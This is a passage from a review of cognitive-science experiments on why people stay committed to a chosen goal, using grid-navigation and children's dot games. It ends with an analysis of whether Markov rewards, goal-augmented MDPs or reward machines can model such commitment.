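where hits are correct presses of the first key after dog-then-cat, false alarms are presses of the same key after duck-then-cat, and z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A child with 90 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms scores 2.1. With 50 per cent false alarms, she would score only 1.3.

Children with higher scores chose old dots more often (correlation 0.40). Older children tended to do better on both tasks, but the correlation was still 0.32 after the researchers allowed for age. The scores therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often children of the same age chose old dots.

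Zhai and colleagues argue that commitment depends on proactive control. They consider the reverse implausible because the animal task involves neither an intention nor a series of decisions, and they say that no clear third factor could affect both tasks. Boredom fits poorly as a third factor. A bored child who pressed keys at random would choose old dots about half the time, which is less often than a typical six-year-old and more often than a typical five-year-old, so boredom should produce opposite correlations in the two age groups. In an earlier abstract with the same title, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported a positive correlation in both. Memory is harder to exclude, since a child who can remember the duck for a second may also be better at remembering which dot she meant to eat next.

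The five-year-olds might also have had trouble turning round. If the children's game placed its dots as the adults' game did, the old dot was often behind the player and the new one to the side or ahead. A child who found it easier to keep going the same way would choose more new dots, whether or not she was distracted when they appeared. Children who are better at stopping a habitual response could then do better at both tasks without planning further ahead.

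For these reasons, the results do not establish Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that five-year-olds cannot commit to a goal. Children aged 4 to 6 in Chu and Schulz's study often stayed with the character they had chosen to help, even when this meant copying a harder drawing. They had made an explicit choice, and no rival suddenly appeared on the screen. Five-year-olds may be able to keep to a goal under those conditions but lose track of the next one in a fast game. Making each new dot fade in slowly would test this directly. If sudden appearances are what distract younger children, these children should then choose old dots about as often as six-year-olds do.

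## Why people commit

In the dot game, the children who were best at keeping information in mind also chose old dots most often, so commitment may take mental effort. It can also take extra steps, as it did for players who turned back to the farther restaurant. Researchers have proposed several benefits that could make up for the extra effort and steps. A settled goal could reduce how much someone has to think, protect her plan from distractions, keep her motivated until she finishes, or make her behaviour easier for others to understand. All these proposals imply that people will persist with goals, but they have different implications for how people will act at a crossroad and around others.

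### Saving thought

Resource rationality is the view that apparent errors can be the best use of limited time, attention and computation. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues apply it by working out how someone who cannot consider every possible action and outcome should plan. Goals can save such a person a lot of work. If she has four options at each of ten moves, there are about a million sequences to search. If she picks a halfway point and plans each half separately, there are about 2,000. The study of 806 people and 30 environments in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* supports the idea that people choose such halfway points partly to reduce planning.

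People also save effort by leaving things out of account. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a simplified picture of the task. The value of a picture c is

V(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where π_c is the plan a person would make using that picture, U is how well the plan works in the real task, and C is the mental cost of the picture. Ho, in *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, describes experiments in which people found their way through mazes and then reported which obstacles they had been aware of. The formula helped to predict their answers even after the researchers allowed for simpler influences, such as how far an obstacle was from the path.

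A simplified view of a problem can hinder people when the task changes. In a classic problem, people have to mount a lit candle on a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf, but people tend to overlook this because they think of the box only as a container. Psychologists call this functional fixedness. In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) attribute it to the effort of keeping details in mind and the effort of switching to a different view of the problem.

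They tested the explanation in two online studies, the first with 377 adults and the second with another 294. People moved through mazes made of blocks with notches in them. Ho explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the notches were of little use at first but later offered shortcuts. People ignored them at first and tended to keep ignoring them once they became useful. In the first study, people had 12 training mazes and then 8 test mazes, and the kind of training they received strongly affected what they did in the test. A model with both costs explained their choices best, and the cost of detail also predicted their reaction times.

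Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the notches in mind takes 2 units of effort and changing one's picture of the maze takes 3. For someone new to the mazes, a shortcut worth 4 units is worth noticing, because 4 is more than 2. Someone who has learnt to see only blocks would have to do both, which takes 5 units, so in that maze she does better to walk round. If many such mazes lie ahead, changing her picture would soon gain her more than the effort it takes, and she would put it off only if she were short-sighted.

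A player on the grid might similarly keep only one restaurant in her mental map. After the engineered push, switching would save her two steps, but she can't discover this until she thinks about the other restaurant again. Consistent with this explanation, 70 per cent of players persisted without a pause and 30 per cent persisted when forced to pause.

### Where there is little to save

Finding a new route on the open map takes almost no planning. The map has no barriers, so every efficient route to either restaurant consists of some steps up and some to one side, in any order. If people persisted to avoid working out a new route, they should rarely have persisted here, but most players did. Persisting could still have let them avoid comparing two distances.

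In the kitten stories, staying with the chosen job didn't even spare participants that computation, because they had learned from the survey that it was the longer one. Some stayed with it anyway. Someone who explains commitment by limited computation could reply that choosing between two families of kittens is hard, and that people avoid reopening hard questions. This reply doesn't work for the restaurants, which differ only in location.

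Holton, Niv and O'Reilly also point out that people can be more flexible about means than about ends, which the cost of switching between mental pictures does not fully explain. Someone who has decided to make lasagne and finds that the shop has no pasta sheets may drive to another shop, which means a new plan, and never consider making a curry. The players in the notch experiment were rigid about means, so their behaviour shows that switching costs exist, but not that these costs keep people attached to goals.

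Self-binding is harder still to explain as a way to save effort. To recognise the fixed-future path, a player must work out whether each turning keeps the second restaurant within efficient reach. A player who only wants to get to her own restaurant can take either turning without knowing this. A player who takes the fixed-future path might recover some of the effort by not having to think about the second restaurant again, but little of the trip is left.

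*Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) makes two related arguments. First, the easiest way to choose between equally good paths is at random, and people did not choose at random. Second, people who reached the crossroad later had more time to think, so they should have been closer to the planner's even split, but they were farther from it. The second argument assumes that players spent the extra time comparing the paths, but they may have spent it settling on a restaurant, in which case more time would produce more commitment.

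### Protection from interference

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly accept that settling on a goal saves effort, and argue that it also protects decisions from passing temptations. For example, someone who decides in the morning to cook may walk past a takeaway that evening and briefly prefer it, as in hyperbolic discounting. If she has stopped weighing up alternatives, she may not even notice the takeaway. In one experiment they cite, people reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognise a word for a relevant temptation, such as "basketball".

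Algorithms that separate choosing a goal from pursuing it would provide this protection. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly call them Rubicon models, after the river that marked Julius Caesar's point of no return. The person first compares possible goals, then stops comparing and plans only how to reach the one she has chosen. The two phases can use different methods. In one study cited in the review, people chose goals largely out of habit, based on what had brought rewards before, and then planned flexibly how to reach them.

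A strict Rubicon model never gives up a goal, so Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest adding a monitor that keeps track only of the current goal. A planner that compares goals switches when

V(current goal) < V(best alternative)

whereas the monitor tells the person to think again when

V(current goal) < θ

where θ is a stored standard, such as the usual rate of progress. Biologists use a similar rule to explain when animals leave a feeding place. The animal compares its present intake with a remembered average for the area, and does not need to check every other place.

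The monitor would explain why players persisted after the engineered push. The push is only a small setback for a player's own goal, and under the rule it makes no difference that the other restaurant is now closer. The monitor also fits the results of the fishing game, where people with nearly full nets overlooked a glut of crab but still noticed a shortage of octopus.

But the monitor makes self-binding harder to explain. A player who has stopped thinking about the second restaurant has no reason to prefer the fixed-future path, which rules it out, since both paths reach the first restaurant equally quickly. To prefer that path, she must still be keeping track of the second restaurant, at least well enough to avoid it. She could be guarding against later temptation, as Ulysses did, but nothing on the grid tempts her.

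### Rewards that begin with the choice

Commitment may also supply motivation. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people play football for exercise or to see their friends, but want to score once the game begins. Trying to score can guide each movement in a way that trying to stay healthy cannot. Similarly, a child may spend half an hour building a tower and then happily knock it down. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly propose that choosing a goal creates a reward for progress towards it, which keeps people going when their original reasons are too distant or abstract to motivate them.

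In this account, the chosen goal gains a bonus, whereas shielding reduces attention to its rivals. The kitten stories support the bonus, because some participants declined the other job even though they knew it was shorter. The fishing game supports shielding, because a fixed bonus could not produce the players' uneven responses to crab and octopus. Both processes could exist, and shielding may matter more in long tasks where the player has to keep watching several options.

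In the Cognitive Science Society's *What Keeps Us Committed*, Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael distinguish "gritted-teeth" commitment, in which a bored or tired person forces herself to continue, from "engaged" commitment, in which the task absorbs her and she never notices temptations. A project can move back and forth between the two. A trip of ten key presses is probably too short to need much of either, so a motivational bonus on the grid would have to arise almost as soon as a player picks a restaurant.

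Neither explanation accounts for what players did at the crossroads. Both paths bring a player equally close to her restaurant, so a bonus for progress is the same on each.

### Learning one's intention by watching oneself

Cheng and colleagues designed their 2022 model to explain self-binding. They suggest that people who are alone still act as if someone were watching, and make their intentions easy for this imagined observer to read. The model combines an ordinary planner with inverse planning, which the person applies to herself.

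She starts without an intention and plans with restaurants A and B as possible endpoints, choosing at random between equally good moves. After each step, the imagined observer uses inverse planning to estimate how likely she is to be heading for each restaurant.

She carries on as before unless the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold. If they do, she picks A or B as her intention at random, weighted by their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.08, so a split just wider than 54 to 46 per cent is enough to trigger a commitment.

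A step can cross this threshold without taking her away from either restaurant. Suppose A is straight above her and B is above her and to the right. Someone heading for A would nearly always step up, while someone heading for B would step up about half the time and right the other half. After she takes one step up, the observer gives A a probability of about 67 per cent and B about 33 per cent. She therefore commits, with a one in three chance of committing to B. The random draw allows her to change her mind later.

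Once she has committed to a restaurant, the reward for the other disappears from her plans. She also gains a reward for entering states that reveal her intention:

r_declaration = P(next state | chosen intention) / Σ P(next state | each intention)

r = r_intention + α × r_declaration

where α is the importance she places on being readable. At a crossroad where both paths lead efficiently to A but only the open-ended path leads efficiently to B, someone heading for A takes each path half the time, and someone heading for B nearly always takes the open-ended one. For a person committed to A, the fixed-future path therefore has a declaration score close to 0.5/(0.5 + 0), which is 1. The open-ended path scores about 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. Cheng and colleagues set α at 5.5, so the fixed-future path earns about 3.7 units more on that step, and the model strongly prefers it.

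The model reproduced the increase in self-binding as the crossroad came later. At a crossroad on the first or second step, the observer has too little evidence to trigger a commitment. By the fourth step it usually has enough. The fit was close (correlation 0.98), but Cheng and colleagues chose the threshold and α to match the five percentages being compared, one for each distance. A better test is the push back into the ambiguity zone, which they did not use for fitting. The model returned to its original restaurant in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent of people.

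This test involved a tie. On the open map, where persisting takes two extra steps, the model would probably persist almost every time because it no longer assigns any reward to the other restaurant, but over a third of people switched. The model also predicts an even split at an immediate crossroad, which doesn't explain why online players took the fixed-future path there only 34 per cent of the time.

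In the laboratory, 86 per cent of players who reached a crossroad after four steps took the fixed-future path. Players bound for restaurant B have to take the open-ended path, so if half the players had already settled on each restaurant, at most 50 per cent could have taken the fixed-future path, unless their earlier steps had led them to different crossroads. Some players must therefore have chosen their restaurant partly because of the path that led to it, or the route had already favoured that restaurant. Asking players for their destination just before the crossroad would show which explanation is right.

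### Easier to read

If people act for an imagined observer, a real observer should find their behaviour easy to interpret. Cheng and colleagues showed 60 people recorded trips from the crossroad maps. One group watched trips by humans, another by the self-observing model, and a third by the ordinary planner. The recording froze after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 steps, and each time viewers guessed the destination and rated their confidence. At step 8, average confidence in the true destination was 73 per cent for human trips, 75 for the self-observing model and 66 for the ordinary planner. A computer observer using inverse planning showed the same pattern.

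These results confirm that people's trips were more readable, but do little to explain why. The fixed-future path leads to only one restaurant, so anyone who takes it is easier to read, whatever their reason. Cheng and colleagues had already found that people prefer this path. The viewers watched trips from the same experiment, so their guesses are not independent evidence that people were *trying* to be readable.

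Cheng and colleagues offer two possible reasons why people make their intentions clear when alone. Doing so may help them avoid temptation. Or humans may have first learnt to work out what others were thinking in order to cooperate, and later applied the ability to themselves. They compare this to the white of the human eye, which makes it easy to see where someone is looking. A person who can predict her own behaviour can plan around it, much as her friends can plan around a promise she makes.

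Evidence from child development gives this history some support. Cheng and colleagues note that children keep joint commitments with a partner from about three, but prefer old dots only from about six. The age difference could also reflect the difficulty of the tasks, because a partner can remind a child of a shared task and object if she leaves, whereas nobody reminds her which dot she meant to eat.

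### Playing in company

The 2025 experiments tested the social explanation more directly. Cheng and colleagues recruited 200 people, 50 for each of four settings. The first group replicated the engineered push experiment, playing alone in a private room. In the second group, each player saw another figure on the map and believed that a person in another room controlled it, but it was controlled by a softmax planner whose moves did not depend on the player's. In the third group, two people played together on linked screens. In the fourth, each player was alone on the map while someone sat diagonally behind them, reading a book.

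According to the instructions for the shared maps, the two players' tasks were independent and both could go to the same restaurant, so the best way to follow the instructions was to ignore the other figure.

| Setting | Kept the original goal after the engineered push | Extra steps on that map | Extra steps on the first nine maps | When players revealed their destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56% | 1.24 | 0.51 | Used for comparison |
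| Beside a planner they took for a person | 88% | 1.88 | 1.67 | Later |
| Beside another person | 92% | 2.48 | 1.00 | Later, for most of the trip |
| With someone reading in the room | 86% | 1.88 | 0.53 | No reliable difference |

Company made people more persistent in all three settings. On the shared maps, though, players may also have persisted to avoid joining the other figure. They tended to avoid the other figure's restaurant, and the engineered push moved them closer to the restaurant they had not chosen, so for many of them switching would have meant going where the other figure was going. A player could refuse to do this without being more attached to her own goal.

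The group with the reader does not have this problem. Its 86 per cent is reliably higher than both the 56 per cent among people who played alone and the 63 per cent from combining the replication with the original experiment. The difference from the original experiment's 70 per cent is of borderline statistical significance.

The reader could have increased persistence by distracting players, since a distracted player is less likely to stop and compare the restaurants. Cheng and colleagues point out that the reader did not make people less efficient on the first nine maps, but players could do well on those maps without comparing restaurants. Limited attention may therefore partly explain the social result.

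### Avoiding someone else's restaurant

Company also affected which goal people chose. Players beside the planner went to a different restaurant from it on 70.2 per cent of trips, and pairs of people went to different restaurants on 66 per cent. The planner never responded to the player, so people must have caused the separation on trips with the planner.

The planner usually revealed its destination first, and players then went elsewhere 71 per cent of the time. The later the planner revealed its destination, the less often players avoided that destination. When the player revealed first, the two finished at different restaurants on 16 of 29 trips, close to the half expected if players kept to their choice and the planner chose at random. Pairs of people were also more likely to go to different restaurants when the gap between their revealing steps was longer.

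Some players changed course when they and the planner revealed the same destination at the same moment. They kept to that destination 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent when either the player or the planner had revealed a destination first. People can apparently give up a commitment in response to another person's claim, at least while that claim is new.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that people treat an intention as a claim of ownership, as drivers do when they leave a parking space for someone already approaching it. They contrast this with *Pierson v. Post*, an American case from 1805 in which the court awarded a fox to the man who killed it rather than the man who had been chasing it. The players behaved as if pursuing a goal were enough to claim it. A poster by Cheng, Main and colleagues, *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind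 in children's and adults' decision-making*, describes ongoing work in which children aged 5 to 7 also preferred a goal different from the other player's, but only if the other player had revealed one first.

A player who dislikes taking a restaurant that someone else has claimed no longer has two equally attractive goals. A planner that incurs a small penalty for taking it could avoid that restaurant without forming any intention.

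### Slow to reveal a choice

Cheng and colleagues found no sign that people reveal their destinations sooner in company, which they should do if they want to be readable to others. In their inverse-planning analysis, the destinations of players beside another person were harder to infer than those of solo players from 13 to 93 per cent of the way. Destinations were also harder to infer for players beside the planner, from 20 to 47 per cent of the way, but the reported effect size is only 0.004, which is negligible unless it is a misprint.

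Players revealed their destinations no sooner or later with an onlooker in the room than when alone. An earlier abstract by Cheng and colleagues reported that an onlooker sped up commitment, but the full article does not support this. The onlooker therefore appears to have affected whether people kept to a decision, but not how clearly they showed it. This fits better with people wanting to seem steady than with their wanting others to be able to read their intentions.

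Cheng and colleagues explain the delays with a two-stage account. People first avoid committing themselves, perhaps to see what the other player wants, and make their intention clear only once they have one. The researchers attribute commitment avoidance in solo play to the same caution. Their account is consistent with people both hiding and showing their intentions, but it needs an independent way to tell when the first stage ends. Otherwise, any delay could count as caution and any decisive step as commitment.

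### How the explanations compare

The table gives the prediction that follows most naturally from each explanation. Its proponents could often add an assumption to produce another.

| Explanation | Goal perseverance | Self-binding | Commitment avoidance | Temporal leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | Yes, if comparing goals takes effort | No, because telling the paths apart takes effort | No | Yes, because the trip to the old dot is already planned |
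| Protection from interference | Yes, because rivals receive little attention | Only if the person shuts out a rival in advance | No | Yes, if she has chosen the next dot before a rival appears |
| Motivation from the chosen goal | Yes, even when she knows the rival is easier | No, because both paths make equal progress | No | Yes, if the reward begins before she reaches the present dot |
| Self-observation model | Yes, probably more than people show | Yes, increasingly so at later crossroads | No, it predicts an even split | No clear prediction, because it covers one trip at a time |
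| Readability to others | Yes, especially in company | Yes | No, unless people hide their choice at first | Only if observers can infer the next goal |

Varying how hard it is to compare the restaurants would test whether people persist because of limited computation. If the screen displayed the number of steps to each restaurant after the engineered push, players could compare them at a glance. Those who had persisted only because they didn't check should then mostly switch, though a motivational bonus for persisting should still have its effect. A maze in which the other restaurant is two steps closer but hard to plan for should increase persistence only if the effort of replanning affects the choice.

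Researchers could also test why people commit by making the maps more random. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that people adopted simpler strategies as their surroundings became less reliable, more changeable or harder to control. If commitment is one of these simpler strategies, people should compare restaurants less often as drifts become more common, and so persist more after the engineered push, even though frequent drifts make it more useful to look again.

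Holton, Niv and O'Reilly predict that if people commit to save thought, they will commit most strongly when there are many alternatives or when information is hard to get. If people commit to protect themselves from temptation, they should commit most strongly when they expect it. If they commit to motivate themselves, they should be more attached to abstract goals, such as climbing a mountain, than to goals such as eating when hungry. A grid with six equally good restaurants would test the first prediction without adding temptation or abstract value.

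Researchers could test the self-observation model by having a computer make the player's first few moves. If people commit by observing their own actions, moves they did not choose should create little commitment. If they are simply in the habit of continuing in the same direction, it should not matter who made the moves. To test the effect of company, researchers could compare three conditions: an onlooker who can see the screen, an onlooker who cannot, and a distracting task such as remembering a string of digits. If remembering digits increases persistence as much as company did, there is little need for a social explanation.

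### Which accounts still describe a maximiser

Of the explanations for commitment, limited computation most clearly keeps the idea of maximisation. The person maximises the value of her plan minus a penalty for thinking, so only the objective differs from the original MDP. This makes it easy to explain too much, because a modeller can add whatever penalty the behaviour seems to require. Independent measurements limit this freedom, as in the notch experiment, where a penalty inferred from people's routes also helped to predict their reaction times.

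In the motivational account, a person maximises reward, and her rewards change when she chooses a goal. In the account based on protection from interference, she follows a rule of ignoring alternatives. The rule may bring the best results over a lifetime full of temptations, but she isn't comparing outcomes when she follows it. Any maximising would have happened earlier, when she or her ancestors acquired the rule.

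The self-observation model maximises one reward before commitment and another afterwards. Between these two stages, it applies a threshold and makes a random draw. Cheng and colleagues do not derive either step from a larger objective. The threshold might be the best compromise between committing too early and too late, but someone would have to show this.

The social account may or may not fit a reward-maximising planner. If people value a reputation for steadiness, that value is another reward, and they will give it up when the loss from persisting is large enough. But Cheng and colleagues also describe people as filtering out actions that violate a norm, which would make it unacceptable to abandon a goal in public just to avoid an ordinary loss. Repeating the engineered push in front of an onlooker, with losses of two, six and ten steps, would help to show which description is closer.

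## Whether a larger state or a different reward can reproduce commitment

The planner that failed to match people on the grid used one of many possible MDPs. Its state contained only a position, and it had positive rewards only at the destinations. Someone who thinks people maximise reward can accept every result and reply that the experiments refute this planner but not reward maximisation in general.

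Cheng and colleagues do not rule out that reply. They describe desire theory as holding that complex desires require only a complex reward function and no further mental state, yet they tested a simple reward function. They took β from earlier studies instead of looking for the MDP that best fitted their players, and they used the planner mostly as a "sanity check" on their maps. Barriers in one part of a map can subtly change which action is best in another part, so two paths that look equal may not be. The planner's even split was evidence that the paths were equal, but not evidence of how the strongest reward-maximising model would have behaved.

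Changing the reward cannot reproduce commitment if the planner's state contains only its position. The state also needs some trace of the earlier choice. Suppose that a planner without one turns west in ten runs and east in ten others, and a gust then puts it in the same middle cell every time. From that cell it goes west with some probability p, whatever it did before. The ten runs that first turned west return to their first choice with probability p and the other ten with probability 1 − p, so on average half of the twenty return. Making one restaurant more rewarding changes p but not this average. In the ambiguity zone, 19 of 20 players returned to their first choice. A position-only planner could match that figure only if nearly all its runs had first chosen the same restaurant.

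### A planner that remembers its goal

The simplest fix is to add the walker's current goal to the state, which becomes (s, g), where s is her position and g is the restaurant she has chosen, if any. Her first choice carries no penalty. After that she walks towards g, and changing g incurs a switching penalty c, which could represent mental effort, embarrassment or anything else. This goal-augmented model is still an MDP, because its reward depends only on the current state and action, and the planner still maximises reward.

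Suppose the engineered push leaves the other restaurant n steps away and the chosen one n + 2. If V(n) is the value of a restaurant n steps away, and no further drifts occur, the planner persists when

V(n + 2) > V(n) − c

If there is no discount and each step has a penalty of k, two extra steps reduce the value by 2k, so the planner persists when c is greater than 2k. More generally, it will walk up to c/k extra steps to keep its goal, so c/k measures its commitment in steps.

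The discount complicates this. With the rewards and discount that Cheng and colleagues used,

V(n) − V(n + 2) = 5.76 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

Persisting reduces the value by 2.48 units when the other restaurant is 9 steps away, and by 3.78 when it is 5 steps away. If the planner chooses between the two goals by softmax with β = 2.5, a switching cost c of 2.82 makes it persist 70 per cent of the time at 9 steps, which matches the overall figure for people, but only 8 per cent of the time at 5 steps. But players who revealed their choice later were, if anything, more likely to finish at their original restaurant. To keep c fixed, a modeller would have to weaken the discount.

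Another repair rewards progress towards the chosen restaurant instead of charging for a switch. Whether this has any effect depends on the details, as Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make clear in their account of reward shaping. Suppose that each situation has a score Φ, which rises as the walker approaches her goal and is zero once she eats. Each move then earns an extra reward of

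F = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

When the discounted bonuses are added up over a whole trip, the intermediate scores cancel and only −Φ(starting situation) remains. That amount is the same whatever she does next, so the bonus cannot change her choice after the push. If she switches to a nearer restaurant, her score jumps and she collects the difference at once. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time but ignores bad days. Her best strategy is to keep slowing down and improving again. A progress bonus can make a planner persist, but only if the scores no longer cancel, for instance because the planner gets no credit for being close to a newly chosen goal.

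### One switching cost for two games

A switching cost explains more if the same value works in different tasks. Cheng and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their published numbers allow a rough one. In the dot game, their regression had an intercept of 0.47 in favour of the old dot and a slope of 0.56 per step. Dividing the intercept by the slope gives 0.84, so a plan to eat the old dot next was worth about 0.8 of a step.

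After the engineered push, 70 per cent of players accepted a loss of two steps. If they responded to distance as players did in the dot game, their commitment was worth

2 + ln(0.70/0.30)/0.56 = 3.5 steps

The same formula converts the other results.

| Situation | Extra steps to keep the goal | Share who kept it | Implied switching cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dot in the dot game | Various | From the fitted curve | 0.8 |
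| Engineered push, first experiment | 2 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Engineered push, new players alone | 2 | 56% | 2.4 |
| Engineered push, then a forced pause | 2 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Engineered push, someone reading in the room | 2 | 86% | 5.2 |
| Random drift back to equal distances | 0 | 73% | 1.8 |
| Push back into the ambiguity zone | 0 | 95% | 5.3 |

The exact numbers depend on the slope, which comes from 20 people playing a different game, the dot game. If players on the open map were twice as sensitive to distance, 70 per cent persistence would imply a switching cost of 2.8 steps instead of 3.5. Whatever the slope, a cost of less than two steps predicts that most players will switch after the push. With a cost of 0.84 steps and the dot game's slope, only 34 per cent should have persisted. Sampling error does not easily explain the difference between 0.84 and 3.5 steps either. The confidence interval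 for the dot game's intercept corresponds to between 0.2 and 1.4 steps, while the interval for 35 persisters out of 50 corresponds to roughly 2.4 to 4.6. The replication's 56 per cent is compatible with a cost slightly below two steps, but not with 0.84.

A defender of the fixed cost could say that players had no goal on many trials of the dot game. With a switching cost of 3.5 steps and equal distances, a player who had already chosen the old dot would take it 88 per cent of the time, while a player who hadn't would take it half the time. The observed 57 per cent would then mean that players had already chosen their next dot on about a fifth of trials. The 17 per cent who went back for an old dot five steps farther away would suggest nearly half. Either share is possible, and a forced pause could similarly have made players drop a goal. However, this defence shifts the explanation from c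 to the rule for when someone has a goal, and nobody observed the goal itself in these experiments.

### Why a switching cost leaves the crossroads unexplained

At a crossroad, both paths lead equally quickly to the first restaurant. A planner already committed to that restaurant would incur a penalty of c for switching, which lowers the value of the second restaurant. The open-ended path therefore loses the small advantage it had in case of drifts, but the fixed-future path gains nothing. The planner should choose about evenly between them, whereas 86 per cent of laboratory players took the fixed-future path after four steps.

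The switching cost does slightly better at the start of a trip. It gives an undecided planner a reason to stay undecided, because responding to a drift after choosing incurs the cost. This favours the open-ended path, which 66 per cent of online players took at an immediate crossroad. But a helpful drift is so unlikely that the switching cost should produce a much weaker preference than that.

A modeller could instead penalise distraction slightly on every step where the second restaurant remains within efficient reach. The fixed-future path would then be attractive because it ends the distraction. On a 15-step trip, it would avoid up to 15 penalties if the crossroad came at the start, but only 9 if it came after six steps. The preference for this path should therefore be strongest at the start, when people preferred the other path. Cheng and colleagues note that an explanation based on limited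 computation would have to let the computational demands of the two paths vary with the number of steps before the crossroad.

An MDP can reproduce commitment if its state also counts the steps taken so far. With β set to 2.5, the following bonuses for taking the fixed-future path reproduce the laboratory percentages.

| Steps before the crossroad | Laboratory players who took the fixed-future path | Bonus that reproduces the figure |
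|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 44% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.73 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.55 |

The fit is perfect because the model uses five bonuses to fit five percentages, so the table only restates the results in units of reward. The same bonuses do not fit the online players, whose results require bonuses of −0.27 at the start and 0.23 after four steps. The self-observation model nearly matched the original five percentages with only two tuned parameters.

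### What a Markov reward can express

Computer scientists have studied in general which behaviours a Markov reward can make optimal. They start from the reward hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising expected total reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind for Bob, who maximises reward, and she can convey it only by choosing a reward function. One kind of task is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Alice succeeds if all the acceptable policies are optimal for Bob and all the others are worse.

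She cannot always succeed, and an example close to commitment shows why. A walker passes two junctions and can bear west or east at each. She reaches the second junction whatever she does at the first. Alice doesn't mind which way the walker goes, but wants her to bear the same way both times. Let w₁ and e₁ be the rewards for bearing west and east at the first junction, and w₂ and e₂ the rewards at the second, after any discount. The two consistent policies are worth w₁ + w₂ and e₁ + e₂, and the two inconsistent ones w₁ + e₂ and e₁ + w₂. Whatever the four numbers are,

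(w₁ + w₂) + (e₁ + e₂) = (w₁ + e₂) + (e₁ + w₂)

If each consistent policy were worth more than each inconsistent one, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward function can rank the policies this way. In Abel and colleagues' version, the agent must choose a different action in each of two states, which is the same problem with the labels at the second junction swapped. They also mention a grid task, "always move the same direction", that no reward based on position can express.

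Including the first turn in the state solves the problem. The second junction becomes two states, one for a walker who came from the west and one for a walker who came from the east. Bearing west can then earn more reward in the first state than in the second, so the equation no longer applies.

Abel and colleagues also devised a method that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with others that differ from one of them by a single action, and it runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They applied it to batches of 200 random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every batch, some tasks had no suitable reward, and tasks were less likely to have one when their acceptable policies were less alike. Commitment to either of two opposite restaurants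 is a task of this kind, because its acceptable policies choose different actions in almost every state.

They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any single function working in all of them. Fitting a separate reward function to each map would therefore not show that players had the same desires throughout.

Abel and Ho informally restate the main theorem as if *every* finite environment had an inexpressible task. The original theorem is only that some environments have one. An environment with one state and two actions has none, because Alice can give a reward of 0 for any action she accepts and −1 for any she rejects.

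*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the direction result from a general property. If two policies are both optimal, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. So no Markov reward can make a random mixture the only optimal policy, and this rules out rewarding a player into playing rock, paper and scissors equally often as the single best strategy. Reward alone therefore cannot produce the 64 or 86 per cent at the crossroads. Either the softmax rule supplies the randomness or different players have different rewards.

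### The condition that commitment breaks

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) looks for the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences over whole histories of observations and actions. Four of these conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility. The first, completeness, requires that, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this excludes goals a person cannot compare.

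The fifth condition is new. Let A and B be two ways the future could go, let t be a step that comes first, and let u be the utility of a history. The condition then amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step can weaken a preference between two futures, or remove it, but never reverse it.

A preference for keeping to one's choice violates this condition. Let A be a meal in the west and B a meal in the east. A walker who wants to finish what she has started prefers A after a step west and B after a step east. By the formula, the first preference requires u(A) to be greater than u(B), and the second requires the reverse. Bowling and colleagues find the same violation in the example with two states and note that a larger state removes it. If the walker's observations include her current goal, a western meal reached as planned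 and one reached after a change of mind are different futures, and she can rank them differently.

Bowling and colleagues stress that their theorem is about people's goals, not how people behave in pursuing them. A player's preferences could satisfy all five conditions, and she could still walk to the farther restaurant because she didn't check the distances. The theorem therefore identifies what a modeller must add if players *wanted* to persist.

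Scoring two conflicting desires separately, instead of combining them into one number, does not help with commitment, at least in the obvious version. Bowling and colleagues do say that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more tasks than a single reward, a result they credit to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). But suppose the walker keeps one tally of westward turns and another of eastward turns, and a policy is acceptable if both tallies reach some minimum. The consistent policies score (2, 0) and (0, 2). To accept both, the two minimums must be zero, and then the inconsistent policies, which score (1, 1), are acceptable too.

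Another pair of tallies would work, although neither represents a desire for a restaurant. One could count west at the first junction and east at the second, and the other could count east at the first and west at the second. Each consistent policy then scores (1, 1) and the inconsistent ones score (2, 0) and (0, 2), so requiring at least one on each tally selects the two consistent policies.

### Reward machines

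A reward machine is a systematic way to give a reward function memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe it in *Reward Machines* (2020) as having a finite number of internal states. It moves between them when certain events happen in the environment, and its current state determines which rewards are available. The rewards may be non-Markovian in the environment's state alone, but they are Markovian once the machine's state is included. A machine with a single state can express any ordinary Markov reward.

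Three working states are enough for the walk to dinner. The table leaves out the penalty for each move and the rows for heading east, which mirror those for heading west.

| State of the machine | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
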